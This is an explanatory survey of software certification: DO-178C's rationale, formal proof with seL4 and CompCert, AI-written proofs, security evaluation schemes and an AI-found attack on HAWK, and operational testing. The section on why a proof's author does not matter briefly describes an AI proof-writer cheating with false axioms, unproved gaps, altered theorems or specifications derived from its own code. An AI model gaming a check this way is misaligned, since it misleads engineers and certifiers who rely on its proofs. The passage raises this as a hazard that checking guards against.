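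DO-178C lists what a team must show but rarely explains why showing it is enough. In work for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the missing argument. They stayed as close as possible to the text, avoided guessing at reasons, and finished the reconstruction before judging it.

At Level D, the main argument has two premises: the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements, and the program correctly implements the high-level requirements. If both are true, the software is correct and is therefore taken to be acceptably safe. A second argument, about planning, configuration management and quality assurance, supports confidence in the evidence for these premises. Everything that Level A adds to Level B belongs to this second kind of argument, giving more reason to believe that the software is correct without changing the criteria for correctness.

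Showing that software is correct shows that it is safe only if the system requirements already include everything needed for safety and the safety engineers have assigned the right software level. Both conditions depend entirely on work outside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work badly in other industries where software developers write their own requirements.

They also found that the reasons for most objectives were missing. For example, Level D requires showing that high-level requirements are compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable, while Level C also requires them to be verifiable. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why the first four are enough for Level D, so the reconstruction could only state that they are. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members mostly agreed that the objectives were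 necessary, but not on the reasons, and even less on why each objective belonged to a particular level.

The project contributed to the FAA's work on "overarching properties", a small set of general properties that applicants could argue for directly instead of following DO-178C's objectives.

### The missing link to failure rates

The lack of reasons matters more because nobody has measured what the objectives achieve. The acceptable rate for a catastrophic failure is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one, but Level A adds only two objectives to Level B and requires independence for 12 more. Nobody has shown that these additions make software even twice as reliable, let alone a hundred times.

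Some evidence suggests that MC/DC and the extra independence required at Level A achieve very little. In 2001 Andy German and Gavin Mooney reported on an analysis of military aircraft software that had already met DO-178B. They found safety-critical errors even in Level A software, and no discernible difference between Levels A and B. Many of the errors found by the analysis might never have caused a failure in flight, but if the extra requirements had a large effect, Level A code should have had noticeably fewer errors than Level B code.

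Defenders of DO-178C point out that, as Rushby noted, no passenger crash had been ascribed to software error up to 2011. Western-built jet airliners flew very roughly 700 million hours between the publication of DO-178B in 1992 and 2011. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a rate of fatal software errors below about 1 in 230 million hours for all the software on an aircraft combined. That record is strong, but it does not demonstrate a rate of one in a billion hours for each failure condition.

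But Rushby credited part of this record to factors outside the standard. Many of those aircraft also carried software approved under earlier editions, and they had back-up systems and pilots who could recover from a fault before it caused a crash.

Verocel's projects provide more direct evidence. Romanski and colleagues cite industry statistics from 1997 that imply about one serious defect reported per thousand lines in the first year after delivery, or about 250 in Verocel's code. Customers reported no serious defects, only a few minor errors that Verocel had already documented. But these are the company's own figures, and its customers had removed many errors before the work began. Even if the whole improvement is real, it reflects the combined effect of all the objectives, so we can't tell whether Level A's extra work contributed.

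## Mathematical proof as certification evidence

Tests can execute all of a program's code and still miss errors, because they try only a few of the possible inputs. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a line of code that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with each number as the smaller, cover it completely, but the program still crashes if the larger number is 0. The paper does not mention a second error, which occurs when the lowest signed 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, is divided by −1. The result is one more than the largest value such an integer can hold.

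A mathematical proof covers every input, so it cannot succeed until somebody has dealt with every case. Engineers call the techniques for producing such proofs formal methods. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, recognises three kinds: abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof.

### Abstract interpretation

An abstract interpreter calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the invented brake controller reads two lever sensors, which each give a number from 0 to 4,095. The program multiplies the difference between the readings by 10 and stores the result in a 16-bit integer, which can hold −32,768 to 32,767. The difference is between −4,095 and 4,095, so the product is between −40,950 and 40,950, and the tool reports a possible overflow. If the programmer multiplies by 8 instead, the range shrinks to −32,760 to 32,760, which fits in the integer,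 so the tool has proved that this line never overflows.

The method can also raise false alarms. If the program calculates s = a + b and later s − b, the result is always a, which is never negative. But a tool that tracks only ranges puts s between 0 and 8,190 and s − b between −4,095 and 8,190, so it may warn about a negative number that cannot occur. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Astrée, a tool specialised for one family of control programs, raises almost no false alarms. Astrée can analyse 500,000 lines of such code fast enough for industrial use.

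### Model checking

A model checker explores every state a system can reach. Suppose the brake controller can be off, armed or braking, and the thrust levers can be forward or back, which gives six combinations. The requirements forbid braking with the levers forward. The checker starts with the controller off and the levers back, and tries every possible event in every state it reaches.

The checker finds a path to the forbidden state. The pilot arms the brakes, the aircraft lands and starts braking, and the pilot then pushes the levers forward to take off again. The designers had allowed braking to start only with the levers back, but forgot to stop it when the levers move. Once they add that rule, the checker reaches only the five permitted combinations.

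Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so 30 of them give about a billion. Ten 32-bit numbers give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers therefore often check a simplified model, and the result holds for the real software only if the model matches it.

Heiser (2021) points out in *Verification and seL4* that model checking and abstract interpretation run automatically but generally prove only specific properties. Showing that code does everything its specification requires usually takes deductive proof, which is much more work.

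### Deductive proof

For a deductive proof, an engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true when the function starts (the precondition) and when it finishes (the postcondition). A tool then works out what has to be proved, and a theorem prover tries to prove it, sometimes with human help.

Leroy (2014) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. If x ≥ y it returns x, and otherwise it returns y. Leroy lists 15 tests for it, but a proof needs only two cases. In the first case the function returns x, which is at least as large as y because the program has just checked that x ≥ y. In the second case it returns y, which is larger because x < y.

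Two of Leroy's tests reveal a mistake in the second case. Computers use a value called NaN, "not a number", for the result of calculations such as 0/0, and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. The function therefore returns 0 for the inputs (NaN, 0) but NaN for (0, NaN). The proof fails until the engineer adds the precondition that neither input is NaN. Anyone who calls the function must then prove that the inputs meet this condition.

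### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-333 lets applicants use proof instead of tests for many objectives, if they can justify it. The three techniques suit different jobs.

| Technique | Typical question | Work it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | Can a calculation overflow, or an array index go out of range? | Tests and reviews for run-time errors |
| Model checking | Can the system reach a forbidden state? | Reviews of the design, and some tests of sequences of events |
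| Deductive proof | Does this function do what its low-level requirement prescribes? | Unit tests with normal and abnormal inputs |

Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, because a proof does not run the code. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) lists the four activities that replace it. The team shows that it has proved every requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs. It checks that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. It shows that no output depends on an input it should not depend on. Finally, it looks for code that no requirement calls for. DO-333 requires the team to do this search by review or other non-formal analysis, because no practical formal tool can find all such code.

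Most proofs concern the source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code compiled from it. The team therefore also has to show that compilation preserved the proven properties.

Tests on the target computer remain compulsory because only they show that the software and the hardware work together. Another reason to keep many of them, according to Souyris and colleagues, is that manufacturers often develop a new flight computer and its software at the same time, and software tests also expose defects in the hardware. Airbus engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, so they still check these by testing.

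### Unit proof at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus has used deductive proof in place of some unit tests since 2002, including for software on the A380 and A350. DO-178B did not provide for this, so the company had to negotiate it with the authorities as an alternative method.

*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a later process in which Airbus developers write all low-level requirements as formal contracts. They can then prove or test each function against the same contract. Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. It had not reached that goal by 2018, but expected to save 50 percent on the first two projects.

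*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports on two years of use by about 60 developers, each with 12 days of training. They proved 98.5 percent of 3,315 C functions and tested the rest. Ten percent of the functions needed a hand-written loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Only 2.3 percent needed a person to guide the prover. By then Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops itself.

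These figures show that ordinary developers can use proof on a large scale, but they don't measure how many errors it prevented or how much money it saved. Airbus also found that some developers wrote the code first and the contract afterwards. As with reverse engineering, the contract may then merely restate the code.

Dassault provides clearer evidence about the work involved. It tried formal analysis on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred conditions. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of these conditions, and deductive proof the rest. According to Moy and Ledinot, setting up the analysis took about a person-month, as much as one round of the manual analysis it replaced. The company therefore saved no time on the first release, but about a person-month on each later one.

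### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code always behaves as its specification prescribes. This also rules out whole classes of errors, such as writing past the end of an array or never returning from a call.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500, and that the proof took 200,000 lines. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, or one for every 300 lines of verified code. The developers thought they could repeat the work in less than ten, because much of the effort had gone into research and new tools. They found 16 bugs by testing and using the kernel before they began verifying the C code in earnest, and another 144 during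 verification.

Later proofs show that programs running on the kernel cannot change or read each other's data without permission. For some processors, the developers have also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved. This includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. Devices that can write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so the proof holds only if they behave properly or are absent. The proof about secrecy does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

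The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. In the same period, they found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The same developers wrote both the verified and unverified code, so this is strong evidence that the proof works.

### The CompCert compiler

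CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, a method called differential testing.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported errors in every compiler tested, but those in CompCert were only in parts that the proof did not cover. About six years of processor time revealed no case in which the latest version of CompCert generated wrong code. In one earlier error, CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because its model of the processor did not include that limit.

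CompCert's proof does not cover assembling and linking. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains that an ordinary assembler and linker produce the final executable, and a separate tool checks it against CompCert's output.

In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. According to the CompCert project, this was the first time using a compiler had earned certification credit for critical avionics software. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the machine code. In 2018, Airbus had named this computer as one of its next projects for formal development, so reaching certification took years even with an existing proof.

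### Wrong specifications and later changes

A proof shows only that the program matches its specification. If the contract for Leroy's function requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs, a function that always returns infinity satisfies it. The engineer also has to require that the result be one of the two inputs, and no prover will detect that this requirement is missing.

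Assumptions about the environment are just as important. If engineers had analysed the Ariane software using Ariane 4's velocities, they could have correctly proved that the conversion never overflowed, but the proof would not have applied to Ariane 5.

A change to the code can also invalidate a proof, sometimes one about code far from the line that changed. Many of seL4's proofs depend on invariants, such as the rule that no two objects overlap in memory, and every part of the kernel has to preserve them. Engineers can rerun the old proofs and see exactly which ones fail, which is the advantage over testing. But repairing them takes skill, and the proof files related to seL4 had grown to about 500,000 lines by 2015.

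### Proofs written by AI

Proof has been expensive mainly because experts had to write it, and AI models can now do much of the writing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

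Proofs about software tend to be longer than those in mathematics benchmarks and depend on many project-specific definitions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. It proved 52 percent of 660 theorems from seL4. In earlier work, GPT-4 proved 27 percent of a different selection. The researchers gave their model relevant definitions and previously proved lemmas, which makes the task easier than it would be in a new project.

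Larger models do better. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs from real systems written in Rust. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 17 percent of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 50 percent, while the strongest Anthropic models completed a large majority without human help. A custom set of tools raised o4-mini to 41 percent but did not help the strongest models. The researchers left out one run of Claude Opus 4.5 to save money.

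By contrast, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) found success rates of only 0 to 12 percent for six freely available models on 100 theorems. Each model had a single attempt at each theorem, which is a severe handicap because an agent that can run the checker can read its error messages and try again.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove one stage of another compiler correct. They guided the agent and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof.

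Two projects from autumn 2026 are much larger. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

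The proofs for the libraries are 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof, but length is a poor measure of what a proof achieves. A library with all the security properties that Claude proved can still return wrong answers, whereas seL4's proof of functional correctness rules this out for the kernel. The proofs in both projects extend to the compiled code, so the results do not depend on trusting a compiler.

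### Why the author of a proof does not matter

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing who found them. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a proof regardless of who wrote it. It accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The part of the checker that people have to trust, called the kernel, can be small even if the proof has millions of lines. An AI model that writes proofs therefore needs no tool qualification of its own, as long as a qualified checker examines everything it writes.

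The author could still cheat by adding a false axiom, marking a gap "to be proved later", or quietly changing the theorem. Xena therefore advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet done so systematically.

The kernel can also contain errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, and links to two reports on such errors from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. Another is a Rust translation, so an error in Lean's own compiler is unlikely to affect both. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that the kernels fail independently, but a false proof would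 now have to pass all of them.

Checking a proof with more proof-checking kernels cannot establish that the theorem is the right one. If a model derives the specification from its own code, the proof can succeed even though the code is wrong. Somebody who knows the aircraft has to read the specification, including every definition it uses. Trying the specification on examples also helps. seL4's developers still test their verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

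## Evaluating software that will be attacked

Safety assessors calculate failure rates on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause a failure. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number and misbehaves for exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible values. If one random value arrives every second, the program will fail about once every 136 years. But an attacker who finds the bad value by studying the program can send it on the first attempt, and then send it to every other machine running the same software.

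Fault trees have the same problem. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker who has learned to disable each of them can disable both at once. Security evaluators therefore estimate how much time, skill, access and equipment an attack would take, rather than how often it will happen. Proofs like seL4's are more reliable against attackers, but an attacker can still look for ways to violate their assumptions.

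### Threat analysis for an aircraft gateway

Suppose a supplier adds a data gateway to the invented airliner. The gateway reads brake wear from the aircraft's control network and sends it to the airline's mechanics over the internet connection that passengers also use. This creates a possible route from a passenger's laptop to the brakes.

Aviation's two main security documents are DO-326A, which sets out the process, and DO-356A, which describes methods for carrying it out. Engineers list what an attacker could do to the aircraft electronically and rate the effects by severity, as they do for failure conditions. A false brake command above V1 is catastrophic whether a fault or an attacker causes it. A falsified wear reading might be major, because mechanics could leave worn brakes on the aircraft. Stolen readings have no safety effect, though the airline may still want to protect them.

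The engineers then trace the attack routes to each effect and judge how difficult each route is. If a severe effect is too easy to cause, they add protection. Here they could install a one-way link, which lets data leave the control network but lets nothing in. The brakes now depend on that link, so its developers must work to a high security assurance level, the counterpart of a DAL. Testers also try to get a command through the link. DO-356A calls this refutation, because they are trying to disprove the claim that the link is secure.

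EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes have required protection against such attacks since 2021, while the FAA has mostly required it through special conditions for individual aircraft types. These rules cover the aircraft's design, but a mechanic's infected laptop can undermine a well-designed gateway, so the EU's Part-IS rules cover organisations. They have applied to design and production companies and aerodromes since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control since February 2026. Each organisation must manage the information security risks that could affect flight safety and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

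### Common Criteria

The aviation authority approves the gateway only as part of an aircraft. If the supplier also wants to sell it to defence ministries, the ministries may ask for a Common Criteria certificate for the gateway itself.

The supplier first writes a security target, which identifies the exact version and configuration, the threats, the security functions and the assumptions about the environment. Applicants usually start from a protection profile, a template for one class of products such as smart cards (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). The assumptions are important for buyers to read. One version of Windows earned an EAL4 certificate on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which is true of few computers on the internet.

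The supplier also chooses an evaluation assurance level. Each level adds to the evidence required by the one below it.

| Level | Main evidence added | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the functions against their description | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design, the developer's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests, security of the development site | Basic |
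| EAL4 | Detailed design, source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a semiformal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Mathematical description of the design | High |

Even EAL7, the highest level, does not require a proof about the code, so seL4's proof goes further in this respect. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the product also meets some requirements from outside its level.

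The last column of the table determines how hard the laboratory tries to break in. Evaluators look for possible weaknesses in published reports and in the supplier's documents, and then test them. Common Criteria's evaluation methodology gives points to each attack that works. Suppose the testers used a malformed maintenance file to get past the gateway's protection. The attack took an expert (6 points) up to two months (7 points) and required easy access to a gateway (1 point), along with public documents and ordinary computers (no points). The total is 14.

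An attacker with basic attack potential can carry out an attack rated at up to 9 points. The limit is 13 points for enhanced-basic potential, 19 for moderate and 24 for high. EAL4 requires resistance to enhanced-basic attackers, and EAL5 to moderate ones. If the laboratory finds an attack on a gateway that rates 14 to 19 points, the gateway would fail at EAL5 but could still pass at EAL4.

According to Janovsky and colleagues, an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Other countries may not fully recognise a high-level certificate. More than 30 countries recognise each other's certificates, but since 2014 they have generally done so only up to EAL2 or for jointly agreed protection profiles.

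The EU has replaced its members' national certification schemes with a common one, the EUCC. Its two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on the attacker the product must resist. France issued the first two certificates in 2025, according to ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025). The national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by the evaluation company atsec.

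### Cryptographic modules and the FIPS 140-3 queue

The gateway encrypts what it sends. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use a validated cryptographic module, meaning the hardware or software that holds the keys and runs the algorithms. The current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. At the higher levels, hardware must also resist physical tampering. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and then a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the laboratory's report.

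Most of the delay comes before that review starts. The sec-certs project, which grew out of research by Janovsky and colleagues, tracks the official queue. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module shows 377 days in the queue up to June 2026. The module waited 329 of those days for a reviewer, and the review and corrections took the other 48. An Intel module waited for 250 of its 341 days in the queue, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Two modules are a small sample. The queue has recently become shorter, falling from 244 modules on 24 July 2026 (*FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 201 on 6 September, according to a later sec-certs snapshot.

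On 21 September 2026, all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list (Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies should no longer buy modules with these certificates for new systems, but they do not automatically have to stop using them in existing systems.

The change left agencies with fewer modules to choose from just as they needed new algorithms that can resist attacks by quantum computers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of these algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released both in April 2025, and its validated module followed about 19 months later, in November 2026.

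The gateway's supplier can avoid most of this wait by using OpenSSL's validated module unchanged, and can get a certificate for that module in its own name. But the certificate covers only the operating environments that the laboratory tested, and adding the gateway's environment takes a separate submission. If the supplier writes its own module, it should allow about a year for the queue, plus time for the laboratory's tests.

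### Authorisation to operate

A US military unit that buys the gateway still needs permission to connect it to a network, even though the gateway has both certificates. This permission, called an authorisation to operate (ATO), covers a system in a particular use, including the people and procedures around it. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) describes the process. The programme office finds a senior official with authority over that type of system and rates the sensitivity of the data. It then selects security controls, such as access rules and software scans, from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred. After an assessment, the official either refuses or accepts the remaining risk and grants approval for up to three years.

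Nobody publishes reliable figures on how long approval takes. One firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that it took up to 36 months, and that more than half of the projects lost time just getting access to the necessary websites. There is no central directory of the officials who grant approval, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different forms and expectations. Programmes therefore shop around for a lenient or available official, much as vendors may do with Common Criteria laboratories. The officials answer for security breaches but have had little reason to fear the consequences of delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for approval.

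In spring 2025 the Defense Department launched the Software Fast Track, which is meant to replace older approvals (Breaking Defense, 2025). In September it announced a new framework based on automation and continuous monitoring. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 then required deadlines for approvals, an appeal procedure and written reasons for delays. But in 2026 the department's chief information security officer was still promising an overhaul. He complained that documents were outdated and wrong within six months, according to GovCon Wire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says*.

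Carroll argues that most of these reforms help with software updates to systems that are already approved. A new supplier loses most of its time earlier, looking for the right official and the requirements, and the reforms do little to shorten that search. Because the figures are missing, it is also impossible to tell whether approvals have become faster.

### Whether certified products have fewer vulnerabilities

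Janovsky and colleagues compared Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates and 274 of 3,725 archived ones, or about 7 percent overall.

The true share is probably higher. Their software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database, and 362 of these, or 53 percent, had a vulnerability. That figure is probably too high for certified products in general, because products often enter the database only when somebody reports a flaw in them. The smart card industry rarely uses the database, so the researchers left smart cards out of the rest of the analysis.

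Products with higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer known vulnerabilities (the correlation was −0.02, where −1 would mean a higher level always goes with fewer), but their vulnerabilities were less severe on average (−0.28). Stricter vulnerability analysis had a slightly stronger link to lower severity (−0.34). This may be because evaluators find the worst flaws, but vendors may also choose high levels for small, simple products that would have had fewer severe flaws anyway.

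About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were already public on the date of certification. Some of these may be false matches, because the matching software treats a flaw in version 5.1 as likely to affect version 5.1.2, which may contain the fix. The most common weaknesses, such as buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

The study can't answer the buyer's question because it has no comparison group of similar uncertified products. Such a comparison would be difficult, since the number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how many people look for them. The evidence does show that certified products still need to be checked for vulnerabilities.

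Certification can introduce a weakness. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) gives the example of a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. When switched on, the FIPS version ran self-tests that left predictable data where there should have been random numbers. The ordinary version did not have this flaw.

### Certificates and patches

A certificate applies to one version of a product, so a vendor that fixes a vulnerability ships software that the certificate does not cover. If the vendor waits for a new certificate, its customers keep running software with a known flaw. FIPS has a shorter route for fixing published vulnerabilities, and Common Criteria allows minor changes without a full evaluation, but vendors still have to prepare a submission. Installing patches in a hurry also has risks, including outages.

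Many vendors seem not to update their code after it is validated. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* reports that 324 of 415 validated modules (78 percent) had no recorded public update after validation. Some of these modules were validated recently and may not have needed an update, so the figure does not show that 78 percent have unpatched flaws.

Janovsky and colleagues read 25 Common Criteria maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the scope of the evaluation, but their reasons are in reports that are not public.

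The code around a certified component also matters. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, published by Unmitigated Risk and written by an adviser to the security firm Binarly, describes flaws that Binarly found in U-Boot, a program that starts many devices. U-Boot checks the signature on a device's software before running it. The cryptography was sound, but there were flaws in the ordinary code that prepared the data for it. Certificates often don't cover that code.

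A flaw in one certified component can spread to many products, whose users may not know they are affected. In 2017 researchers disclosed that a certified library from the chip maker Infineon generated weak keys, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. Estonia's identity cards used the library. All EU members had received a memo in June, but it named two other products and a company that had built the chip into them. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with these cards.

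### HAWK and how long a review stays valid

Common Criteria and FIPS laboratories check how a product uses its cryptographic algorithms, but they do not test whether the algorithms are strong. They rely for that on public review by cryptographers, which NIST, the US standards institute, organises as a competition. HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, survived two rounds and two years of this review.

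Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The one researcher supervising it mostly gave advice on project management, and had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

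The expected work to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

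Flaws like this have been discovered late before. SIKE, another candidate in a NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Long scrutiny still provides some assurance. AES, the most widely used cipher, has had more than 25 years of review, compared with two for HAWK. Mythos made the best attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack remains completely impractical and does not work on the full cipher.

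Security evaluations measure the effort an attack takes, and that effort has changed. The attack on the invented gateway scored 14 points because an expert needed up to two months. If an AI model lets a proficient engineer (3 points) find it within a week (1 point), the same attack scores 5. The gateway would then fail at every level, even with no change to its software.

A security review is valid only for attackers roughly as capable as the reviewers assumed. Common Criteria certificates typically last five years, but Anthropic reports that within a year its models went from failing to analyse the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A fixed period of validity makes little sense when attackers improve that quickly. It would be better to record which tools the reviewers used and how much effort they put in, and to repeat the review whenever much stronger tools appear.

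Carroll goes further for government systems, proposing that AI agents continuously attack each system once it meets a small set of critical controls. These attacks would replace most of the remaining checklist. That would address outdated reviews, but Carroll presents no trial of it. Carroll also acknowledges that people may trust the agents too much and that a collection of their findings would itself be a target.

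People also have to check what the models find. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because the researchers could run it. Mythos took about a week to discover the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A laboratory that adopts such tools will need more people who can judge the results, and vendors will need a way to deliver fixes much faster than the FIPS queue now allows.

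## Testing the system with its operators and training them

Engineers can review, prove and attack software without its users, but they have to test it with pilots to learn whether a pilot will notice a warning and respond in time. Early versions may be dangerous, so engineers start by simulating almost everything in these tests and replace the simulated parts with real ones as the system matures.

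### From simulation to silent running

For the invented automatic brakes, the tests might run in this order:

| Test | What is real | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The program | Wrong logic, across thousands of landings a night | Slow processors, bad wiring |
| Real hardware with simulated inputs | The program and the brake computer | Late responses, computers that misread each other's messages | Errors in the model of the aircraft |
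| Fault injection | The same, plus a deliberate fault | Back-ups that don't take over, warnings that don't appear | Faults nobody thought of |
| Full simulator | The cockpit and the pilots as well | Warnings that pilots overlook or misunderstand | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
| Field trial | The aircraft, the runway and the weather | Vibration, radio interference, spray on sensors | Rare events, and ones too dangerous to provoke |
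| Silent running | Everything, but nobody acts on the output | Disagreements with the existing system in ordinary use | How people react to the output |

To inject a fault, testers might cut a wire, freeze a sensor reading or corrupt a message. They should inject the original cause and let its effects spread. If a broken connector sets off the warning about the lever sensors and also disables two other instruments, testers who only switch on the warning will not learn about the other two failures.

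In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new system receives live data alongside the existing one. A hospital can run a diagnostic model this way for months and compare its answers with the diagnoses patients eventually received. This tests the model on its true operational profile without risk to anyone.

Silent running is less informative about a system that controls something. If the new brake controller would have braked two seconds earlier, the speeds it receives from then on come from an aircraft that did not brake at that moment. Only the first disagreement in each landing is therefore reliable evidence.

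### When to believe a simulator

Engineers verify a simulator by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its behaviour with measurements of the real system. Part 60 of the FAA's rules sets out how to do this for flight simulators that replace training in an aircraft. In a simulated take-off, for example, the airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the values recorded in a real aircraft, and the height within 20 feet. An FAA notice listed by ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, describes both initial and continuing qualification. Qualification continues because a simulator can stop matching the aircraft when either one changes.

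A close match between a simulator and real data is evidence for the simulator only in the conditions the data cover. For decades, airline simulators modeled full stalls poorly, partly because manufacturers had recorded few of them. The FAA tightened its simulator requirements in 2016, after several accidents in which crews had mishandled a stall.

Some tests are possible only in a simulator. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) credits a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment with making an adequate test of the F-35 fighter possible. It could recreate dense enemy defences that nobody could set up in open air. For the same reason, engineers have no real battle to compare it with, so they have to validate its parts separately, such as the model of each radar and missile. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E found that weak verification and validation of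 simulations was a common shortfall in test plans.

### Tests by the maker and tests by typical users

The US Defense Department distinguishes developmental from operational testing. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), an advisory body, developmental testing aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use production-standard equipment in conditions as close to real use as safety allows.

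Systems usually turn out less reliable in operational tests than in developmental tests. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares the two sets of results for 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004 and gives four likely reasons for the gap. Developmental tests use highly trained operators, who often know what will happen next. The tests also tend to leave out the enemy, and they simulate some of the system's functions.

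One of its examples is a military vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, contractor technicians operated the turret while the vehicle stood still and drew power from the base. The turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share rose to 60.4 percent.

For every 100 failures elsewhere in the vehicle, the turret therefore failed about 9 times in the developmental test and 153 times in the operational test. If the rest of the vehicle was equally reliable in both tests, the turret failed more than 17 times as often in the operational test, and the vehicle as a whole failed more than twice as often.

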